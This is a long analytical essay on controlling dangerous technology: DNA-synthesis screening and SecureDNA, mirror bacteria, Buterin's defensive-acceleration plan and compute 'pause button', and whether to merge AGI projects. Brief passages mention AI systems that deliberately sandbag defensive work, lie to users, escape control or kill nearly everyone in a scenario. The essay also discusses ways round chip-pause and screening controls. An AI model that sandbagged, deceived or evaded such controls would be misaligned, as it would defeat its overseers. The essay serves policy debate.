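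Hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, became popular in the same way, but the FDA made that mistake worse by authorizing its emergency use in hospitals on 28 March 2020, after President Trump had praised the drug and before any good trial had finished. On 5 June RECOVERY's leaders announced that it did not help. In the trial's final results, 27% of patients given the drug had died, compared with 25% of those who were not. The FDA withdrew its authorization on 15 June.

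## DNA synthesis and mirror life: control by companies and scientists

Governments ran most of the controls described so far, but in two areas of biology, companies and scientists have tried to restrain themselves with very little law behind them. DNA manufacturers check what their customers order, though these checks have large gaps. Many biologists have agreed not to build a kind of bacterium that could kill on a vast scale. That agreement has held, but nobody has yet been able to build such a bacterium.

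### How companies screen orders

A customer sends a DNA synthesis company a sequence, written in the four letters that stand for DNA's building blocks, and the company makes and ships the molecule. Laboratories use this DNA to develop vaccines, cancer treatments and much else, but it can also be used to make a virus. Scientists first assembled an infectious virus from synthetic DNA in 2002, at more than $10 per letter. The price has since fallen more than a thousandfold, and the number of people with the necessary skills has grown from dozens to many thousands, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024).

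In 2006 a Guardian reporter had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a flat in London, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). Three years later five large manufacturers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Under the protocol described in Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, members compare the full sequence of every gene order with a database of regulated germs, check the customer, keep records, and refuse and report suspicious orders. Since 2017 they have agreed not to make any DNA whose closest match is smallpox.

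Membership in the consortium is voluntary, and its members make about 80% of the world's synthetic DNA. But a malicious buyer whom a member refuses can try a company that does not screen. Companies also have a financial reason not to screen. As the head of a synthesis company, Gammack writes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning customers away, so a company that skips it may win the business. The consortium tests companies when they apply to join, but as of 2022 it did not require them to pass again later.

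Better screening at each company would only partly solve this problem. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this field. One is for 90% of suppliers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even then, a buyer who tried five suppliers at random would have a 41% chance of finding one that missed the danger. If suppliers reported every dangerous order they caught, however, the authorities would hear about nine in ten such buyers after their first attempt, and each further attempt would add to the buyer's risk of arrest. Monrad and colleagues also want companies and governments to limit what they disclose so that bad actors can't tell which suppliers have weak screening.

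### Two tests of screening

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested the whole process with the FBI's approval. His team ordered DNA from 38 companies, all of it from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed over 50 million people. Esvelt (2024) told a US Senate committee that 36 of the companies shipped it. The consortium's members did little better than the rest. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish Flu killed 50 million people* (2024), 12 of the 13 members in the test shipped the DNA, which means that 24 of the 25 other companies did too. Only one company recognized the hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval.

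Esvelt acknowledges that the 1918 virus might not cause a pandemic today, and US law did not require the 36 companies to screen. But the result shows that the 80% figure, which measures how much DNA comes from companies that have promised to screen, is weak evidence of how many dangerous orders they stop.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues, 2025) describes a second test, led by Microsoft researchers, of whether screening software could recognize dangerous proteins after AI had redesigned them. The software missed thousands of altered versions. The researchers then worked with the software's makers to fix it. After the update, the tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec. The altered proteins existed only as computer predictions, so nobody knows how many would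 have worked.

The software makers released their fixes before the study appeared in October 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers also kept the most sensitive data out of the published paper and let a non-profit organization vet the people who ask for it. Similar secrecy worked poorly for the NSA's Windows flaw, but here it came with a repair and a publication date. No government ordered these steps. However, a fix protects only companies that install it and act on its warnings, and the researchers did not test whether companies do so.

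### SecureDNA

A government could close many of these gaps by having one central office screen every order. But customers' orders contain trade secrets, and a complete list of dangerous sequences could guide an attacker, so an office that held both would be an attractive target for spies. SecureDNA, a free system run by a Swiss foundation, tries to provide shared screening without such an office. Its designers include Ronald Rivest and Adi Shamir, two of the three inventors of RSA.

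Baum and colleagues describe a process that works roughly as follows:

1. Biologists divide each known hazard into short fragments, add variants likely to have the same effect, and remove fragments that also occur in harmless genes.
2. A secret key turns each fragment into a code. The database stores only the codes.
3. When an order arrives, the DNA company's computer divides it into fragments too. It disguises each one with a random number and sends it to several key servers.
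4. Each server applies its share of the secret key to the disguised fragment and sends back the result. The company's computer combines the results and removes the random number, which leaves the fragment's code.
5. The company's computer sends the codes to the database, which looks for exact matches. It returns an acceptance, an alert or a denial, with a signed and dated record of the check.

The disguise works because the order of the two calculations does not matter. In the usual version of this technique, the company converts the fragment to a number m and picks a random number r, and the key is k. The company sends m^r, and the servers return m^(rk). The company then undoes r, which leaves the code, m^k. This keeps m hidden from the servers and k hidden from the company. As in the Diffie-Hellman method, the calculations use remainders after division by a large number, which makes it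 impractical to work backwards.

| Party | What it learns | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| DNA company | The order, and whether it matches a hazard | The rest of the hazard list |
| Key servers | How many fragments the company is checking | The order or the hazard list |
| Database | How long the order is, and which codes it matches | The order itself, or what the codes stand for |

Splitting the key protects it from theft. In the designers' example, any three of five key servers can do the work together. The designers suggest changing the key shares about every two weeks. If each server had an independent 1% chance of being hacked between changes, the chance of hackers getting into at least three would be about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 if one server held the whole key. The system could also keep running with any two servers offline.

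That calculation assumes independent servers, which the prototype did not have. One organization ran all three of its key servers on Amazon's cloud, so a single breach or court order might have affected all three. The protection works only if separate organizations, preferably in different countries, run the servers.

The design also leaves some central power with the foundation, which issues the digital certificates that synthesis companies and national biosafety authorities need. If governments made the system compulsory, the foundation could shut out a company or a country's laboratories. The design would also let scientists add a new threat without telling anyone else what it was, although every entry in the prototype was public. Hiding an entry would keep the information from attackers, but outsiders could not check it for mistakes or abuse.

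SecureDNA's designers tested it on 67 million base pairs (letters) of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made. It denied 0.41% of the genes, all of them closely related to a listed hazard. The designers estimate that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would be denied at first. A laboratory with permission to study a germ can get a digital pass from its biosafety officer and order the DNA without delay. The main weakness is that no company has to use SecureDNA. Its designers also expect AI-designed proteins to make screening gradually less effective.

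### Binding rules in 2026

The United States has gone furthest towards making screening compulsory. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy, NSTM-6, that requires anyone who receives federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. It takes full effect in October 2027. The suppliers must check their customers, keep records for at least eight years and use screening tools verified by NIST, the standards agency. Flagged orders will go to authorities such as the FBI. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years.

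NIST will test suppliers, whereas the consortium largely relied on their assurances. NIST will also maintain the official list of dangerous sequences, so an omission could affect every certified supplier at once.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells only to them can still skip screening, and a later president could withdraw the policy. Congress is considering two bills. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) reports that the Senate version would direct the Commerce Department to make gene synthesis providers screen orders and customers. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in calling for such a law, according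 to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers have a commercial reason to support a law, because it would impose the same costs on competitors that now undercut them.

The British government published guidance in 2024, and ministers were still considering a screening law in August 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that includes screening and reporting duties, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* reports that the proposal had not reached formal scrutiny in the European Parliament and Council by mid-2026.

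National laws would still not cover suppliers in other countries. About 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that a US law could influence foreign suppliers without a treaty, because those that wanted American customers would have to screen. This would work best on large exporters, since a small supplier with no American customers would lose no sales by ignoring the law.

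### The horsepox synthesis

Screening is meant to stop people who have no good reason to order dangerous DNA, so it does little about a respected laboratory whose reason other scientists find unconvincing. In 2016 a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta in Canada rebuilt the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is not a serious danger to people and may be extinct in nature, but it is related to smallpox. The American drug company Tonix supported the work because it hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine.

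Evans told a WHO committee about the result and argued that it settled an old dispute over whether anyone could rebuild such a virus. Critics replied that safer smallpox vaccines already existed and that the demonstration mainly helped people who might want to make smallpox. The demonstration also weakened the case for destroying the last two official stocks of smallpox virus, since doing so would no longer guarantee that smallpox was gone.

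Many specialists thought the experiment unwise, but it went ahead because one team disagreed, an example of the unilateralist's curse. Publication likewise needed only one willing journal, and PLOS ONE published the paper in January 2018 after two leading journals had declined it. In the same way, a buyer refused by one DNA supplier can try another. Nobody is known to have misused the work, and Tonix has not yet brought a horsepox vaccine to market.

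### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, but living things use only one. Their proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can make the opposite forms, which are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed. Nobody has made one, and biologists working in the field thought in 2024 that doing so was at least a decade away.

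In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science against trying to create mirror bacteria. They included the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, and several people whose own research could have led to a mirror cell. Immune systems recognize many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might escape most of the body's defences. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it either. The scientists feared fatal infections in people, animals and plants, with no natural check on the spread. They asked funders not to support the creation of mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, but they wanted research on mirror-image molecules to continue.

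Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the scientists who warned about mirror life, had been working towards a mirror cell and changed course after studying the dangers. Because she gave up a research programme, the warning is more credible than one from outsiders.

Scientists discussed the warning in 2025 at meetings in California, Paris and Manchester, and the organizers planned another in Singapore. Some funders have pledged not to pay for attempts to create mirror life, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium. Scientists mainly disagree over how far short of a living cell to stop, because some of the machinery a mirror cell would need could also produce drugs. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, a leading maker of mirror-image enzymes, has argued against broad limits on the molecular work. Andrew Ellington of the University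 of Texas compared the proposed ban to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime 30 years later. The comparison is weak because society can live with cybercrime but could not take back a mirror bacterium that had spread through soil and water.

Scientists' restraint about building mirror cells depends more on money and reputation than on law. Building one would take a large, skilled team years of expensive work, most of it dependent on grants. Medicine has little need for a living mirror cell, since chemists can already make many useful mirror molecules without one. The Biological Weapons Convention would forbid a mirror cell only as a weapon.

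### When voluntary restraint works

Biologists had restrained themselves once before. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976 NIH turned the agreement into rules for the laboratories it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as the experiments proved safer than people had feared.

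Asilomar was easier in one important respect, because scientists had to wait only months before resuming work they badly wanted to do. Opponents of mirror life are asking for a pause with no end date. Biologists after Asilomar could also learn about the danger gradually by starting with weakened bacteria, whereas the scientists who warned about mirror life in 2024 doubt that any containment or built-in weakness would be reliable enough for a mirror bacterium.

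The Asilomar organizers left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was building up Biopreparat to apply the same new techniques to weapons. A voluntary agreement among scientists provides no way to detect or stop secret work.

Restraint has worked best where few groups could go ahead, little money was at stake and the warning came early. Berg's pause had all three advantages, since only a few laboratories could do the experiments and Genentech, the first company founded to exploit them, did not exist until 1976. DNA suppliers are numerous, compete on price and lose revenue whenever they refuse an order. The horsepox synthesis needed few people and involved only a modest commercial interest, but there was no wide debate beforehand.

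Mirror life has all three advantages for now, but it would have to keep them for a very long time. Suppose ten groups could one day make a mirror cell, and each had a 1% chance per year of deciding to try. The chance that at least one would try within 20 years is 87%. If each group's yearly chance were only 0.1%, it would still be 18%. Better tools will also increase the number of capable groups. The scientists' agreement is therefore most valuable for giving governments time to pass laws and arrange inspections. A ban should be easiest to pass now, while no company has a mirror-cell product to defend.

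## Buterin's plan for decentralized defence

Vitalik Buterin would rather make attacks with dangerous technologies fail than rely on voluntary restraint to delay access, or on Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon to catch people who get access anyway. He calls his programme d/acc, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority.

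In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin argues that free societies survive best where defence is easy. Mountains have helped keep invaders out of Switzerland, which leaves much of its government to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum. Stateless peoples in the highlands of Southeast Asia also owed much of their independence to difficult terrain. On the open Eurasian steppe, where attack was easy, rule was harsh. Where attack is easy, Buterin expects either a catastrophe or a protector who offers safety and then stays in charge permanently.

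These examples support the claim only loosely. Afghanistan is mountainous but has rarely had a free government. Denmark is flat, and Germany overran it within hours in 1940, yet Denmark is now one of the freest countries in the world. Since 1949 it has relied on the protection of the United States, which has not taken over its government. Easy defence helps small free societies, but a powerful protector that answers to voters and allies can sometimes keep them safe too.

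### What each part of the plan is for

Buterin explains d/acc by removing one element at a time. Without the emphasis on defence, it becomes a drive to build everything quickly and give it to everyone. This is close to effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Spreading power widely may prevent a dictatorship, but it makes attacks no harder and lets more people carry them out. Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon, one of e/acc's founders, in a podcast episode that a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) summarizes.

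Without decentralization, the plan depends on a trustworthy central authority. Buterin's main evidence against relying on one is the record of health authorities during Covid-19. For *My techno-optimism*, he also ran nine small online polls asking whether people would prefer advanced AI to be delayed by ten years or monopolized by one group with a ten-year lead. In all nine, most respondents chose the delay, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. The respondents were his followers, who don't represent the public, but the result suggests that even people who like technology distrust a monopoly.

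Without acceleration, the plan becomes a general slowdown. Buterin objects that delay gives up large benefits, since technology has done far more good than harm. He also argues that whoever cheats on a slowdown gets ahead. He counts nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far but does not expect such restraint to last forever.

He divides defence into four kinds:

| Kind of defence | Examples |
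|---|---|
| Physical | Power, food and internet supplies that keep working when trade routes fail |
| Biological | Clean indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, vaccines that many places can make |
| Cyber | Software and hardware that attackers cannot break into |
| Information | Tools that help people recognize scams and false claims |

Cyber defence covers cases where reasonable people agree on who the attacker is, such as when someone breaks into a bank account. They often disagree on who the attacker is when the threat involves information, so information defences have to draw on the judgement of many people.

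Buterin prefers defences to bans partly because groups find it hard to agree on what to punish. He once advised Gitcoin, a scheme that lets small donors direct money to shared projects, to let people pay to reduce a project's funding as well as increase it. Many participants hated the change. Without a trusted authority, people can often agree to build a defence, such as a water filter, even when they can't agree on whom to blame for the pollution.

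### A pandemic in 2042

Buterin illustrates the plan with an imaginary outbreak in 2042. The day after scientists identify the virus's genetic sequence, people can download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect it from a single breath or from 15 minutes in a room. People expect a public recipe within weeks for a vaccine that any modern medical facility could make. Most people take no action, because filters and ventilation already clean the air indoors. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, so each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak is over in two months.

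Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) gives rough estimates of how much defensive measures could reduce the spread of disease. It responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which AI systems with goals of their own kill nearly everyone, mainly with engineered germs. Buterin suggests that better air quality could cut transmission fourfold, quickly telling infected people to stay at home could cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system might cut it by a further factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would cut transmission 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune, so an 18-fold cut would only just stop the most contagious forms.

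However, those figures assume the defences are in place everywhere. If clean air covers only half of the contacts that spread a disease, transmission falls to 62.5% of its previous level (0.5 + 0.5/4), a 1.6-fold cut instead of a fourfold one. The table repeats this calculation for all three defences, assuming they work independently.

| Share of contacts covered | Better air | Fast testing | Immune boost | All three together |
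|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0-fold | 3.0-fold | 1.5-fold | 18-fold |
| 90% | 3.1-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 11-fold |
| 80% | 2.5-fold | 2.1-fold | 1.4-fold | 7-fold |
| 50% | 1.6-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 3-fold |

At half coverage, the defences would only just stop a disease as contagious as the first strain of Covid, and measles would still spread quickly. But even partial protection would slow an outbreak, giving people time to make a vaccine. Partial surveillance offers no similar benefit when one missed attacker is enough to cause a disaster. Filters also protect against natural diseases and laboratory accidents, and they work without anyone having to identify an attacker.

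### Liability before a pause

The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people who worry about AI. They said half a century might be long enough to build all these defences, but AI that matches human abilities could be three years away, with superintelligent AI three years after that. In response, Buterin proposes starting with legal liability and adding a pause on AI hardware only if liability looks too weak.

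Buterin distrusts rules based too closely on present conditions. SB-1047, a failed California bill, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model similar in quality to the leading ones for a reported $6 million. Under liability rules, nobody has to predict which models will be dangerous. Companies choose their own precautions, and courts make them pay if those precautions fail.

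Buterin would put liability first on the people who use an AI system, because they decide what it does. Since many users could not pay for a large disaster, he would extend it to the companies that offer or develop the system. He also suggests holding owners responsible for equipment that an AI hijacks to cause catastrophic harm. Applied to ordinary hacking, such a rule would have given organizations a strong reason to install Microsoft's fix before WannaCry struck, but it would also have punished hospitals that were victims of the attack.

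Other checks besides courts are possible. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* describes how insurers could charge more for careless use of AI, medical boards could refuse to certify unsafe tools, and buyers could insist on professional standards. But the institute leaves governments to deal with theft of the strongest models and to set danger thresholds, since no local body can do either alone.

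Liability gives companies too little incentive to prevent the largest disasters, because a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage, and some precaution would halve that risk. The precaution is worth $5 billion to society (0.5% of $1 trillion) but only $50 million to the company (0.5% of $10 billion). Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, though no insurer could pay a trillion dollars either. Buterin also concedes that liability does little about armies, which are hard to sue.

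### Three signatures a week

If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. One way to do this relies on digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge it. The scheme would work roughly like this:

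1. Manufacturers put a secure module in every new industrial AI chip, but not in consumer devices.
2. Each week, three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, sign a message allowing chips to run.
3. Each chip's module checks the three signatures and lets the chip work for another week.
4. If any signature is missing, the chips stop.

Because any one body can cause a pause by refusing to sign, the scheme is good at catching real emergencies but prone to false alarms. If each of the three bodies independently refuses with probability 0.7 in a real emergency, the chance of a pause is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. If each independently refuses with probability 0.05 in a false alarm, the chance of an unnecessary pause is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

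| Rule | Pause in a true emergency | Pause in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides alone | 70% | 5% |
| Any one of three can stop the chips (Buterin's rule) | 97% | 14% |
| Two of three must refuse | 78% | 0.7% |
| All three must refuse | 34% | 0.01% |

If nine in ten scares are false alarms, Buterin's rule is better than requiring two refusals as long as missing a real emergency does more than about 6.5 times as much harm as an unnecessary pause. That is easy to believe for a disaster on the scale he fears, especially since the bodies could end a mistaken pause the following week. But if the bodies all relied on the same advisers and always made the same decision, requiring three signatures would be no better than requiring one.

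The scheme also works in the opposite way to the Security Council veto that Baruch opposed, which blocks action. Under Buterin's plan, the chips stop if the three bodies do nothing, so a government that wanted to keep them running would need the consent of all three.

### All chips or none

Every chip would accept the same weekly signatures, so the bodies could not authorize one machine without authorizing them all. An official could not shut down a newspaper's computers while sparing the government's, or quietly exempt an ally's data centres. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a more conventional system in which a central authority gives chips limited licences and can refuse to renew them for a particular user or country. That would work better against a single cheat, but would give the authority much more power over everyone else.

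Buterin's three bodies would still control AI chips centrally, though they would share that power. Any one of them could threaten to withhold its signature to win a concession, and a hacker who disabled one could stop the world's AI chips. A reserve of a few weeks' signatures would protect against breakdowns but would also delay a real pause. A pause would also stop the AI systems that defenders use, including any that were designing vaccines or repairing software. If the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 let someone forge all three signatures, that person could keep chips running through a pause. The modules would need signatures that resist such attacks and a safe way to replace them.

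When Senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a halt to building large AI data centres, Buterin replied that governments should prepare a "pause button" instead of slowing AI immediately, according to Asianet Newsable. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a moratorium bill in March 2026, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders's Senate office. An American law could take effect without new hardware, but it would bind only one country.

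### Finding and locking the chips

Nobody could use Buterin's button today. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a version that relied on changes to the chips' built-in software could be ready within a year, but a skilled owner might bypass it. Tamper-proof hardware would take several years of research. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) were more hopeful about one design, which they thought engineers could develop and test in under two years and then fit to existing chips.

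Without such refitting, old chips would keep running. If the world's AI computing power tripled every year and every new chip had the module, it would take about two years for controlled chips to supply 90% of the total and more than four years to supply 99%.

Some chips would also be hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that about a million of an estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide may be unaccounted for. If those chips are of average strength, a pause could still cut computing power by up to 95%. But a pause would make hidden chips more valuable, because other chips would have stopped running.

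Large hidden sites are the easiest to spot. A facility with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts of electricity, and its cooling equipment is usually visible in satellite pictures. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and looks like any other building with air conditioning. As developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, smaller sites begin to matter, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail before other controls do. They don't say who would run the inspections. Buterin calls both liability and the pause stopgaps, and expects a task that needs a supercomputer now to run on a laptop about five years later.

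The plan is stronger for new chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, a single Dutch company makes the machines it needs, and three companies supply the special memory. A government would therefore struggle to produce uncontrolled chips in secret. But armies might not need secrecy. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin says the main risk comes from actors linked to the military, and he expects them to demand exemptions. The all-or-none signatures stop officials from sparing military chips that contain the module, but they do not stop a government from ordering chips without one. The Soviet Union built up Biopreparat, its biological weapons programme, under a treaty that banned such work.

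### Mandatory diffusion

Defence against weapons does not stop a company or government from becoming too powerful in other ways. In *Balance of power*, a December 2025 essay, Buterin observes that large institutions used to be clumsy and their skills leaked to rivals as workers changed jobs and competitors copied them. Automation now lets a few people run a huge organization, and customers can use a company's software without being able to study or change it. He proposes mandatory diffusion, which means making the leaders share what they have.

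Some rules already push companies to share or standardize their technology. The European Union requires phones to have a common charging socket, and China has pressed foreign investors to share technology with local partners. Certain software licences require anyone who distributes a modified program to publish the new code. Buterin also suggests a tax that would be higher the more a company kept its technology to itself, and zero if it shared everything.

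Buterin's experience with Ethereum suggests that power does not spread by itself. One program, Prysm, once ran more than 70% of the network's main checking system, so a bug in it could have disrupted most of that system. By 2023 its share had fallen below 45%, after a campaign by people who already believed in decentralization. Forcing unwilling companies to share would require a government, and therefore some central power.

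Sharing a charging socket is harmless, but sharing a dangerous capability increases the number of holders who could cause a disaster. If diffusion raises that number from ten to a thousand, defences must make each holder about a hundred times less likely to cause a disaster to keep the yearly risk the same. Buterin's hypothetical 18-fold protection against germs would not be enough. Mandatory diffusion is therefore safest for technologies that are already hard to misuse, or after the defences are in place. The dispute over open-weight AI models is partly about whether either condition holds.

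### Attacks that armour does not stop

Buterin admits in *My response to AI 2027* that his biological defences do not cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones. No affordable armour protects a city from a nuclear bomb either. He sums up his approach as "armor the sheep" rather than hunt down the wolves. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, replies in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that people do not always have the choice. Police look for murderers because giving everyone body armour would be impractical. Buterin had conceded much the same in 2023. The two therefore disagree mainly about which threats have an affordable defence, and that has to be settled case by case.

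Other participants doubted that defences would come in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, asked why nobody had built an AI that could talk people out of chatbot-encouraged delusions before such delusions became a problem. Abram Demski pointed out that in the scenario AI systems would design the defences, and that the best of those systems would be on the attackers' side and could deliberately do the work badly. Kokotajlo feared that even friendly AI six months behind the leaders would be too late. Tom Davidson was less worried, because an attacker would also need years to build factories and machines, and human experts could check whether an AI was leaving out good ideas.

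Buterin thinks a high chance that an attack would at least partly fail could deter a powerful AI from trying, though he does not claim that defence would always win. The same prospect might also deter governments, which have a lot to lose, but it would not deter the few people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

### Who pays, and what is already in use

Most of Buterin's defences are hard to profit from because they protect people who do not pay for them. For example, a good air filter in a shop protects every customer, but customers will not usually pay extra for it. Publishing the designs makes it even harder to earn money from them. Balvi, a fund Buterin supports, has paid for research on air quality, vaccines and early detection of epidemics, on condition that the results are open to everyone. Its money came from a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, which other funders cannot copy. 80,000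 Hours, a careers organization that interviewed Buterin, promoted a start-up programme for defensive technology at the investment company Entrepreneur First.

Buterin's more ambitious idea is quadratic funding, in which a central pool tops up small donations. A project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the project is due (100 × 1)², or $10,000, while a single $100 donation yields only $100. The formula rewards wide support, but somebody has to fill the pool, and a donor can cheat by posing as many people. Buterin concedes that it often becomes a popularity contest in which useful but obscure work gets nothing. In his newer method, jurors compare pairs of projects, and competing AI models extend the jurors' judgements to the rest.

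Cyber defences have spread fastest. In August 2025 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of a contest for AI systems that repair software. The systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and fixed 43 of them, and also found 18 real ones. Several teams then published their systems for anyone to use. Web browsers have also adopted post-quantum encryption quickly. People can own and check such defences independently, but central organizations did much to put them in place. DARPA ran the contest, and a few browser makers and large websites switched on the encryption for everybody.

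Requiring broad agreement can make information defences less effective. Buterin admires Community Notes, a system on the social network X that attaches a correction to a post only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Meta adopted a similar system in the United States in 2025. A 2025 study by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that more than 90% of notes on X never reached the public. Requiring agreement keeps out many bad notes, much as two judges with vetoes stop more bad projects, but it also holds back good ones.

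Biological defences are furthest behind, partly because millions of building owners would each have to act. In a randomized trial in four South Australian care homes, published in 2025, respiratory infections were about 9% lower with germ-killing ultraviolet lamps in shared areas, a difference small enough to be chance. Residents could still infect one another in their bedrooms, so the lamps may work better in other buildings, but the result is far short of a fourfold cut.

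Public funding has also become less reliable. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, the type Moderna made against Covid-19, worth almost $500 million. The Trump administration also proposed cutting the national programme that monitors wastewater for viruses from about $125 million a year to $25 million. According to the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (2026), the research group SecureBio was urging policymakers in July 2026 to prepare for a "Bio Mythos" moment. The term refers to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic AI model known for its hacking ability.

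## One AI project or several

Buterin's plan leaves AI development with many companies and gives outsiders a way to stop them all at once. Other people would merge the most advanced work into a single project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) reports in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. AGI usually means AI that can do nearly all the economically useful work people do. Others want an international project modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory that European governments fund together. CERN's founding treaty requires it to publish its results. An AI version would have to keep more secrets, because publishing a dangerous model would give it to everyone.

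Supporters of a merger argue that a single project would have no domestic rival, so it could pause for safety tests without losing customers. Security staff could focus on protecting one set of model weights, the trained parameters that let anyone who copies them run the model. The RAND Corporation has concluded that companies may be unable to protect their weights from a determined state without government help. Fewer projects would also mean fewer chances of building a system that escapes its makers' control.

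Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tested this case in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which their research organization, Forethought, updated in 2025. They define a merger as leaving only one Western project doing pre-training, the long first stage that gives a model most of its abilities. The government could do this by combining the companies or closing all but the leader. Having a regulator approve each company's training runs would not count as a merger, because several companies would still hold the models.

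### Races at home and with China

Companies competing to build AGI have a reason to skimp on safety, because a rival can catch up while they run tests. A merger would remove that pressure, but Hadshar and Davidson think the gain might be small. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulators could restrain companies without merging them. Competition also does some good, since rivals look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible. Customers may also choose the safer product if they can identify it.

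Customers have been a weak check on AI companies so far. In the online discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a critic observed in 2025 that several companies had released models that plainly lied, and that many people, including the critic, used them anyway because they were so capable. Davidson accepted this as some evidence against relying on customers, but doubted that a typical government project would do much better.

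The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A longer American lead would give the United States more time to spend on safety, so speeding up now could allow a slower pace later. Pooling every company's computers might lengthen the lead, but China could pool its own. Suppose the United States would reach AGI in 24 months and China in 30, a lead of six months. If pooling makes the American project 20% faster, it finishes in 20 months and the lead grows to ten. If China then speeds up by 20% too, it finishes in 25 months and the lead falls to five, a month shorter than if neither had pooled.

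A merged project might also be slower, with more bureaucracy and fewer competing ideas. China might try to hold it back, for instance by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it hard to pause at the crucial moment, however long their lead.

One commenter blamed the slow progress of fusion power on central funding, which favoured a single type of reactor for decades. Another replied that fusion had been waiting for better magnets and computers. The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to how a merger would affect the speed of AI development, because hardly anyone in the West was building a bomb before it began, whereas several AI companies are already spending heavily. If a merger did slow AI down, the people most worried about safety might see that as an advantage.

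### Guarding the models

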